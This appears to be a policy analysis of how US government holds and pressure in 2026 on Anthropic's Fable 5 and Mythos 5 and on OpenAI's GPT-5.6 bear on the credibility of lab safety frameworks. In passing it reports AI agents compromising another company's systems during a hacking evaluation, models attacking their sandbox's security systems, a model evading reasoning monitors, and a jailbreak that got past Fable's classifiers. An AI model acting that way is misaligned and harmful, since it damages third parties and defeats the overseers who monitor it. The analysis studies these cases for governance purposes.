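# Government Leverage over AI Model Releases and the Credibility of Lab Safety Frameworks

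## What a lab safety framework decides, and how a government can change the outcome

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company states in advance which capabilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards the company must have in place before it trains, uses or releases that model. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the policy requires more safeguards or forbids release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have one.

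The companies wrote these policies assuming that they alone would decide when to release a model. In 2026 the US government began to stop releases, delay them or attach conditions to them, sometimes for reasons that critics called political. So when a model is held back, outsiders can no longer assume that the company found it dangerous. A release is also somewhat weaker evidence that the company judged the model safe enough, if officials may have pressed for it.

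### The frameworks in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, which dates from 15 April 2025. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework.

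OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. In each it looks for "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches the High threshold when it significantly worsens an existing route to such harm, for instance by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical when it opens an unprecedented route. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with High capability, and also during development if the capability is Critical, whether or not it plans to release the model.

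Anthropic's framework relies less on a checklist. It sets out four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research. For each, it gives the company's own plan and, since a rewrite in February 2026, separate recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report arguing that the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. A government acting to prevent cyberattacks, the danger that most worried Washington in 2026, would be addressing a risk that none of the four thresholds covers.

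Google DeepMind likewise defines capability levels and plans mitigations for each. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the latest version of the framework has stricter security but that its new governance section is thin. It also finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little external accountability.

### One model from test to release

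OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which can rule on whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study by human experts. If the model has crossed it, staff write a second report that lists each plausible route to severe harm, a safeguard against it, and evidence that the safeguard works. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a designee, who decides.

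On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra. The company also paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident, in which AI agents running one of its hacking evaluations compromised another company's systems. Its largest training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

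On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) reported OpenAI's firm finding that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. In a test on 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, Astra also discovered and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it built an attack that took over a hardened browser as soon as the browser opened a single file.

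In the same document, the company judged its safeguards sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In other tests, OpenAI gave each model a very hard task and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, reports that Astra could sometimes evade the systems that monitor its reasoning when told to, and the company's willingness to publish this unfavorable result gives outsiders some reason to believe the rest.

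In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that at the Critical level it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The framework gave example safeguards only for High models, and OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It then assessed Astra by the 2025 definition of Critical. Outsiders can see that OpenAI slowed down and can read why it thought the safeguards were adequate, but the framework contained no Critical standard they could use to check those reasons.

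### Findings, decisions and waivers

The conclusion that Astra meets the Critical threshold is a finding, a technical judgement on whether a product meets a standard. Releasing Astra was a decision, which need not follow the finding. Judging whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is partly a finding and partly a decision, because it depends on test results and on how much risk someone is prepared to accept.

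On paper, OpenAI separates assessing risk from making decisions. The Safety Advisory Group assesses risk and makes recommendations, but the chief executive can reject its advice, accept the remaining risk, or decide without the group. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide both whether the assessment is adequate and what to release.

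Both companies can also take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic can argue that its models add little to a danger other developers already pose, but if it relies heavily on that argument, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must approve the Risk Report.

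OpenAI's leadership can change its framework on the advisory group's recommendation. At Anthropic, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold in April and July 2026 and its novel-weapons threshold in May. The company publishes an explanation with each change, which helps, but it is not always clear from the explanation whether the change reflects new knowledge or a looser standard. Anthropic (2026) admits on its page of past versions that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that the next version extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing.

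The people who produce findings matter as much as the rules. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), but OpenAI says the team remains.

### What makes the text binding

Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, and the legal means of enforcing a lab's commitments are mostly in other documents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to impose similar duties from January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signatories use it to show compliance with the EU AI Act, which is binding. The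 European Commission can enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses the Californian and European rules, and Anthropic also covers SB 53 in separate documents. These legal documents can be stricter than the labs' main safety frameworks. OpenAI's covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the "severe harm" in its Preparedness Framework. The top cyberattack tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* is worded almost the same as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, so a finding like the one on Astra matters under both.

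These laws hold a company to a policy that it wrote and can amend, and they do not set a capability level at which it must withhold a model. A court or regulator therefore has something to enforce if a lab ignores its policy, but little if the lab rewrites the policy first.

### The government's levers

The bluntest instrument is an export-control directive, a Commerce Department order that requires a licence before named technology reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals. A company that serves a model over the internet may be unable to tell quickly which users are foreign, so the order can in effect force it to withdraw the model. The department used one against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Such an order overrides the company's release decision but does not change its finding under the safety framework. It may also reduce what outsiders learn, because Anthropic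 lists export-control rules and national-security restrictions among its grounds for redacting a Risk Report.

A government can use procurement to put financial pressure on a lab. Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, effectively blacklisted it. A company the government refuses to buy from can still release its models, but keeping a policy that officials dislike becomes more expensive.

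Voluntary testing agreements let the government make its own findings about a model. Axios reported new agreements between the Commerce Department, whose testing unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A tester with no stake in sales can make a lab's claims more credible. Voluntary testing can also become a condition of release. Around the time of the agreements, the White House was considering a formal review of new models, while some officials wanted early access without the power to block releases. Executive Order 14409 later defined a "covered frontier model" by its score on a classified cyber benchmark, so the public cannot see the threshold.

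Informal requests, in which an official asks a company to delay or hurry a release and the company agrees, leave the least trace of any lever. They work because the government could use its other levers instead. Axios reported that the labs saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". In April 2026, Anthropic made explicit that it may pause a model even where its policy does not require it to. That is sensible, but it means a company could present a delay requested by an official as its own caution without contradicting anything it had published.

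### Holds, pressure and credibility

A government hold is a delay, restriction or withdrawal that a government orders or requests. Pressure to release means officials push a company or an agency to approve, supply or loosen restrictions on a product sooner, or with fewer limits, than the finding supports. A hold need not breach a lab's framework, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to release every model that passes. Pressure to release threatens the minimum that the framework exists to protect. Because OpenAI's chief executive may accept leftover risk, the company could give in to such pressure while still following its written procedure.

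Credibility is the degree to which outsiders can infer a product's real risk from what the framework's owner says and does. Independence is narrower and means only that a finding would have been the same without outside pressure. New evidence from a government does not count as such pressure, so a lab ought to change its finding if CAISI shows it an attack that its own testers missed. OpenAI already takes advice from US officials when it assesses risks. An independent finding can still add little to credibility if the lab keeps it secret or stops basing its decisions on it.

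Nobody can observe what a finding would have been without pressure, so outsiders have to judge from the circumstances whether an intervention may be political. Five questions help them decide.

1. Does the stated reason fit the evidence? A claim about hacking ability should rest on tests of hacking ability. When the evidence is classified, the public can at most ask whether someone outside the chain of command has seen it.
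2. Does the government treat like products alike? Axios reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. If officials restrict one of two comparable models, they need to point to some other difference, such as weaker safeguards.
3. Did officials follow the usual procedure? Skipped notice or a missing written order counts against them, though less so in an emergency, and less again where no settled procedure exists.
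4. Who decided? A technical agency acting within its remit is better placed to judge a model than a political appointee who is in open dispute with the company.
5. Do the conditions for lifting the measure address the stated risk? If the worry is misuse, better safeguards should end the restriction. A demand for a contract or a policy concession suggests that the government wanted something else.

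The answers are evidence of motive, but they can mislead. Officials acting in good faith also follow irregular procedures when a technology is new, and a careful official with a political aim can produce orderly paperwork. Motive also doesn't establish whether a model is dangerous. An official who wants to punish a company may be right that its model is unsafe, and a sincere official may rely on a faulty test. A hold that does badly on all five questions may still have kept a dangerous model from the public, and only evidence about the model itself can settle whether it did.

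## The export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its two newest models. Anthropic had released them three days earlier. It could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so that evening it withdrew both models from all customers worldwide. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

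### Officials' worries before the launch

Mythos models are unusually good at hacking. They can find unknown security flaws, even in code that experts had examined for decades, and combine several into a working attack. In April, Anthropic therefore gave only twelve US technology and financial companies access to the first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could repair their own software before attackers had similar tools. It called the programme Project Glasswing and soon added about 40 US software companies in consultation with security agencies.

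Foreign governments and companies wanted access too. Herrera and Nolan recount that Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to the *Washington Post*, one of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other outlets identified the company as SK Telecom, which denies any such ties.

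Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the White House had threatened export controls over a telecoms company's access, though a source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had cut off the access without needing the threat. The *Post* reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. So some officials wanted to restrict these models before anyone had found a way round Fable's safeguards.

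### The launch and Anthropic's finding

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, which was for the general public, is protected mainly by classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and divert them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected the classifiers to divert requests in fewer than 5% of sessions.

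Before the launch, Anthropic judged the safeguards "robust enough for a general release", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. It had looked mainly for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards and unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. More than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced one. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute took part in the testing, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). At launch, Anthropic also warned that people would probably find narrower jailbreaks.

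None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's safety framework covers cyberattacks, so this finding was not based on one. Outsiders could read how the company had tested Fable, but they had no preset level to compare the result with.

Accounts differ on whether the government explicitly approved the release. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told officials about the release several times and they had not objected. Anthropic later said it had received explicit approval. On either account, officials needed a new reason to reverse course, which Amazon provided.

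### Amazon's report and the letter

Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and obtained a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the problem. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with the White House about something else, and officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

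Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing, so it stood to lose from a shutdown, which makes its alarm more believable. But it also sells its own AI models and might gain from a rival's trouble. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, which does not sound like an attempt to hurt Anthropic in particular. It is unclear whether he expected an export-control order.

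The two sides give different accounts of Friday 12 June. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused either to fix the flaw or to pull Fable. Fortune (2026) reports that senior officials told Politico the order was a last resort and that Bessent had warned Amodei he was making a bad decision. Anthropic's side says the company got a call at 1pm giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no details. A source close to the company denies that it refused to resolve the issue. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21pm, and the models were offline by about 10pm.

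Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. The permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under export controls until his letter of 30 June, and became publicly available again on 1 July.

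### How a rule about foreigners reached every customer

Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell a single company, in private, that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies from supplying specific Chinese customers. By contrast, the letter to Anthropic covered all foreign nationals worldwide.

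The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country legally counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to a French engineer on a work visa in California just as it did to one in Paris, and to many of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, the order took effect immediately, and Lutnick had warned of civil and criminal penalties. Access through business customers was even harder to screen. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that many of these customers had built Claude into their own software, through which foreign staff could use the model without logging in to Anthropic's service.

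Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The first, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give a factual basis for concern about that risk, but knows of no precedent for applying the rule to all foreigners regardless of country.

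A more basic objection is that letting someone use a model may not be an export. A Fable user receives replies to requests but never the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

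Commerce could reply that access might in time give away the technology, because foreign labs can train their own models on huge numbers of Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software even though engineers can, with effort, work back from it to the source code. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

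The procedure is open to criticism for its shaky legal basis and its timing. Ten days earlier, Trump had issued Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government testing. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that the executive order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. BIS also did not consult other departments before sending the letter. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the law did not require it to (S&P Global, 2026).

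### What the bypass gave away

Anthropic's finding and the government's concern are compatible. Anthropic had found no universal jailbreak and expected narrow ones. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about what an adversary would gain by doing so. Sacks thought it would be a cyberweapon, while Anthropic thought it would be help with routine defensive work that many other models already provide.

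Anthropic tested its claim by giving other models the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model tested could produce the one exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model. If these results are right, Amazon's researchers had not reached the abilities that set Mythos apart.

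An interested party ran these tests, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat them on public models. Katie Moussouris, an outsider who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, has read the report and broadly agrees. She writes in her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the behaviour in the report should never have triggered an export control. She argues that defenders need that kind of help every day and that Anthropic could not remove it without making the model worse at defence. However, Anthropic chose to show her the report, and she believes that no other outside expert had seen it. The colleagues who joined her in an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls did so without having read the report.

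The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained in a few days, and an official could fairly ask what a hostile intelligence service might extract with more time. Anthropic answers that it sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so someone who gets slightly past them is still within this "safety margin" and has obtained nothing dangerous. This sensible design makes Anthropic's reading of the report more plausible, but a few days of testing cannot show that no one could have gotten past the margin.

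CAISI, Commerce's own testing unit, was best placed to judge the safeguards. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the later ones and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary, Commerce's technical staff thought highly of safeguards that its secretary had found inadequate. But this is Anthropic's paraphrase, and it includes no test results or dates. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that other parts of the department did this work and named CAISI. He also insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". An account of what CAISI had found by the afternoon of 12 June would support him more than anything officials have said in public.

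### What Anthropic agreed to

The most direct remedy was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained in consultation with the government. It blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic passes the flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

The company's other commitments go well beyond the bypass. They are sorted below, along with the new classifier, by whether they reduce the stated risk (that someone will get past a model's safeguards) or give the government more access to Anthropic's work.

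| Commitment | Addresses the stated risk? | Widens government access? |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier against the reported bypass | Yes, directly | No |
| Round-the-clock monitoring of jailbreak reports, and a programme for outside researchers to submit them | Yes | No |
| Prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, with new safeguards shared for testing | Yes | Somewhat |
| Early access to powerful models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff helping government testers | Partly, since testers may find a bypass before the public does | Yes, and for any national-security capability |
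| Threat-intelligence reports sent to the government before publication | Indirectly | Yes |
| Joint research teams, and computing power for government testing | Only where the work concerns safeguards | Yes |
| A shared voluntary security standard for all developers | Yes, across the industry | Little |
| Work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" | Unclear | Probably |

The last item comes from Lutnick's letter of 26 June, and he did not elaborate. It could mean agreeing on how to test future models, or giving officials a say in when Anthropic releases them. Anthropic describes the rest as a mix of new proposals and work it had been doing with the government for nearly two years, so not everything in the table is a concession. It is also reasonable for a government to want early access from a company whose models can break into well-defended software, though that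 is a lot to obtain in settling a dispute over one narrow jailbreak.

Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. It had filed to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the possibility of another sudden shutdown would have remained a concern during the offering.

### A scale for jailbreaks

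In June there was no agreed scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. After the models returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (none or informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

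Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the results:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker learn the technique?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum rating. Assessors may not lower it, but they may raise it, for example if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software.

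The same jailbreak can change level over time because the first question depends on what else is available. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then, before any other tool could, would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would be a CJS-0 because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

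Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's bypass would also be a CJS-0. That makes the scale convenient for Anthropic, which drafted it, though Amazon is among the partners working on it. Still, if both sides had accepted such a scale before 12 June, they could have argued about whether other models could do what Fable had done, which is a specific and testable question.

As labs release stronger models, a jailbreak that enables a given attack will score lower, even though the attack does no less damage. Anthropic's safety framework has a similar weakness because it makes allowances for competitors' models.

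### Retaliation, leverage or caution

Anthropic was already in conflict with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models. EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that the export controls continued the government's retaliation for that conflict. Sacks had previously called the company "woke", and Just Security saw no clear reason for Commerce to single out Anthropic. Some officials' comments to reporters also sound personal. One said "They screwed us", and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested to Axios that an "attitude fix" might end the dispute.

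The evidence that the order was retaliation for the Pentagon dispute is still thin. Sacks and a White House official both denied any connection, though they would have done so in either case. The settlement is better evidence against retaliation. Commerce lifted the order after 18 days, and none of Anthropic's published commitments concerns military use, although an official who wanted to punish the company could have held out for more.

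The evidence that the order served as leverage is stronger. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the process in Trump's executive order. That process is supposed to be voluntary. An administration official had already told Axios that any model at Mythos' level or above would have to go through the administration. Commerce had previously used export controls as a bargaining tool against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. On the day that Lutnick partly restored Mythos, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

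The case for caution starts with Anthropic's own warning that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. Only safeguards separated Fable from Mythos, and when someone got past them, Anthropic first responded that there was no real issue, according to a source familiar with the administration's thinking. Officials had only hours to judge the extent of the bypass. Withdrawing the model was the safer choice because they could restore access later but could not undo an attack built with it.

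Officials also had reason to doubt Anthropic's control over who used Mythos. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that unauthorised people gained access to the restricted model in April. Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access. Anthropic says officials never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

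Unlike the jailbreak, this second worry explains why Commerce restricted Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. Mythos 5 already lacked some of Fable's safeguards and went only to vetted partners, so a way round those safeguards was no new reason to restrict it. Commerce also let Mythos 5 back first, although it was the less protected model, and only to users Commerce had approved. Both decisions make sense if officials cared mainly about who had the models. Lutnick's letter of 26 June also discusses "diversion risks", meaning the danger that the models would end up with the wrong users.

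Given what officials knew that Friday, a short pause for Fable was defensible. A secret order that restricted both models and applied to every ally and Anthropic's own staff was much harder to justify, particularly once Anthropic had shown that other models could do the same things. The order also took Mythos away from companies that were using it defensively, to repair their software. If the government's real concern was access, it hurt its own case by leaving the public to argue about a jailbreak.

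### Whether the new classifier shows learning

Anthropic can reasonably say the classifier shows its system working as intended. It had said from the start that researchers would find jailbreaks and it would fix them. Amazon found one, Anthropic blocked it within weeks, and CAISI tested the result. The change made Fable stricter, so Anthropic did not lower its standards to satisfy anyone.

Anthropic's view of the danger did not change. On 12 June it called the jailbreaks it had seen benign or minor, and on 30 June it still said that Amazon's technique gave access only to routine defensive work. Its guide to its classifiers, published with the severity scale, lists fixing simple or already known vulnerabilities among the benign uses Anthropic does not mean to block. Anthropic nevertheless trained a classifier to stop the behaviour in Amazon's report, and accepted that more programmers would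 have harmless requests refused. Moussouris later criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that hold back defenders.

The finding therefore looks independent, but the decision about how much harmless use to block does not. Anthropic might well have patched the bypass without the order, but probably more slowly and with fewer false alarms. The pressure pushed towards caution, so it did not make Fable more dangerous. However, outsiders can no longer treat the size of Fable's safety margin as Anthropic's own estimate of the risk, because some of that margin may be there to satisfy the Commerce Department.

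## GPT-5.6 and the unpublished federal review of new models

On 26 June 2026, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but the White House asked it to limit the release, and the public did not get access until 9 July. No law required OpenAI to agree. The executive order President Trump had signed in June called for voluntary federal review of new models.

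### Executive Order 14409

The government already had one way to test models, through CAISI's agreements with AI labs. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that CAISI had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate a model before release and to keep studying it afterwards. Chris Fall had recently become CAISI's director after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job within four days.

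The White House wanted a wider scheme, which some officials publicly compared to the agency that approves drugs, calling it an "FDA for AI". In late May it invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign an order, then abruptly cancelled the event. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the US lead over China.

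On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was nearly identical to the earlier draft. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer passed it to other partners, and the final order cut this to 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the change the industry's "latest victory".

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. A developer may ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and then help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The 30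 days end when those partners receive the model, and the order does not limit how long they may have it before the public does.

The NSA is a natural judge of hacking ability because few organisations know more about attacking computers. But it also breaks into foreign systems, so it has its own use for a model that finds unknown flaws. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of the standards institute that houses CAISI.

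The order also states that nothing in the section on model review authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies cannot cite that section as a source of licensing power, but another clause preserves every power they already have under other laws, and a third denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court. Commerce therefore did not break the order's terms when it used export controls against Anthropic ten days later, even though its action fitted poorly with a voluntary scheme.

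Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system by executive order. He would have needed a statute, and without one the courts would have stopped him.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Newsday. Lennett quotes two critics who objected to it for different reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders thought that a voluntary scheme did almost nothing to protect the public, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote of "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". GPT-5.6 was the first case to indicate which critic was closer to the truth.

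### The request to OpenAI

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The stated reason was security. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards on any model that strong. OpenAI began working with the administration on the release before the Fable order.

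Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June. Axios reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*, a Tom's Hardware article that draws on reporting by The Information, says he warned Altman not to release the model without approval, even though OpenAI had already agreed to wait. In both accounts, Lutnick treated approval as something OpenAI needed. He did not have to make an explicit threat, because twelve days earlier he had sent the letter that took Fable offline.

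Reports also differ on who chose the first customers. Axios referred to "government-approved partners", and Tom's Hardware reported that the government was granting access case by case. But OpenAI said it had chosen trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that it merely sent officials a list.

Altman complied with the request but objected openly. He told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. On launch day he posted the "bad news" that a limited preview had replaced the open launch at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a paper from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, quotes the post and an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" on 8 July. OpenAI made the model generally available the next day.

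### What OpenAI had found

OpenAI's safety framework allowed a general release of GPT-5.6, but OpenAI delayed it and began with a limited launch, citing the government's request. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published with that launch, rates all three models in the family as High in hacking ability and in biological and chemical risk, one level below Critical. It also records OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risks, which was enough for a general release under the framework.

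OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) of 9 July gives the same rating and sets out the evidence. A model is rated High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. One way to reach Critical is to build working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. Sol, the strongest of the three models, solved 96.7% of a set of difficult hacking exercises, which put it above the High threshold.

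To check whether Sol reached the Critical level, OpenAI had it spend days looking for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers. A crash counted only as a lead unless the system running the test confirmed that Sol could do real damage. Sol found credible memory flaws and in some cases gained limited control over the program, but it never completed a full attack. OpenAI thought Sol's main weakness was poor judgement about which leads to pursue at length. These results are fairly good evidence that Sol was below Critical, though a patient attacker with expert staff might have supplied some of the judgement it lacked.

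Even if OpenAI's rating was right, the government could have had grounds for concern, because "Mythos-like" compares the model with a competitor's product and does not correspond to a level on OpenAI's scale. It is also an awkward standard. Axios had reported in the spring that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos, and GPT-5.5 was already in ordinary use in ChatGPT. If that report was right, officials started enforcing the standard one model too late. The classified benchmark might have given them a better standard, but agencies had until August to finish it.

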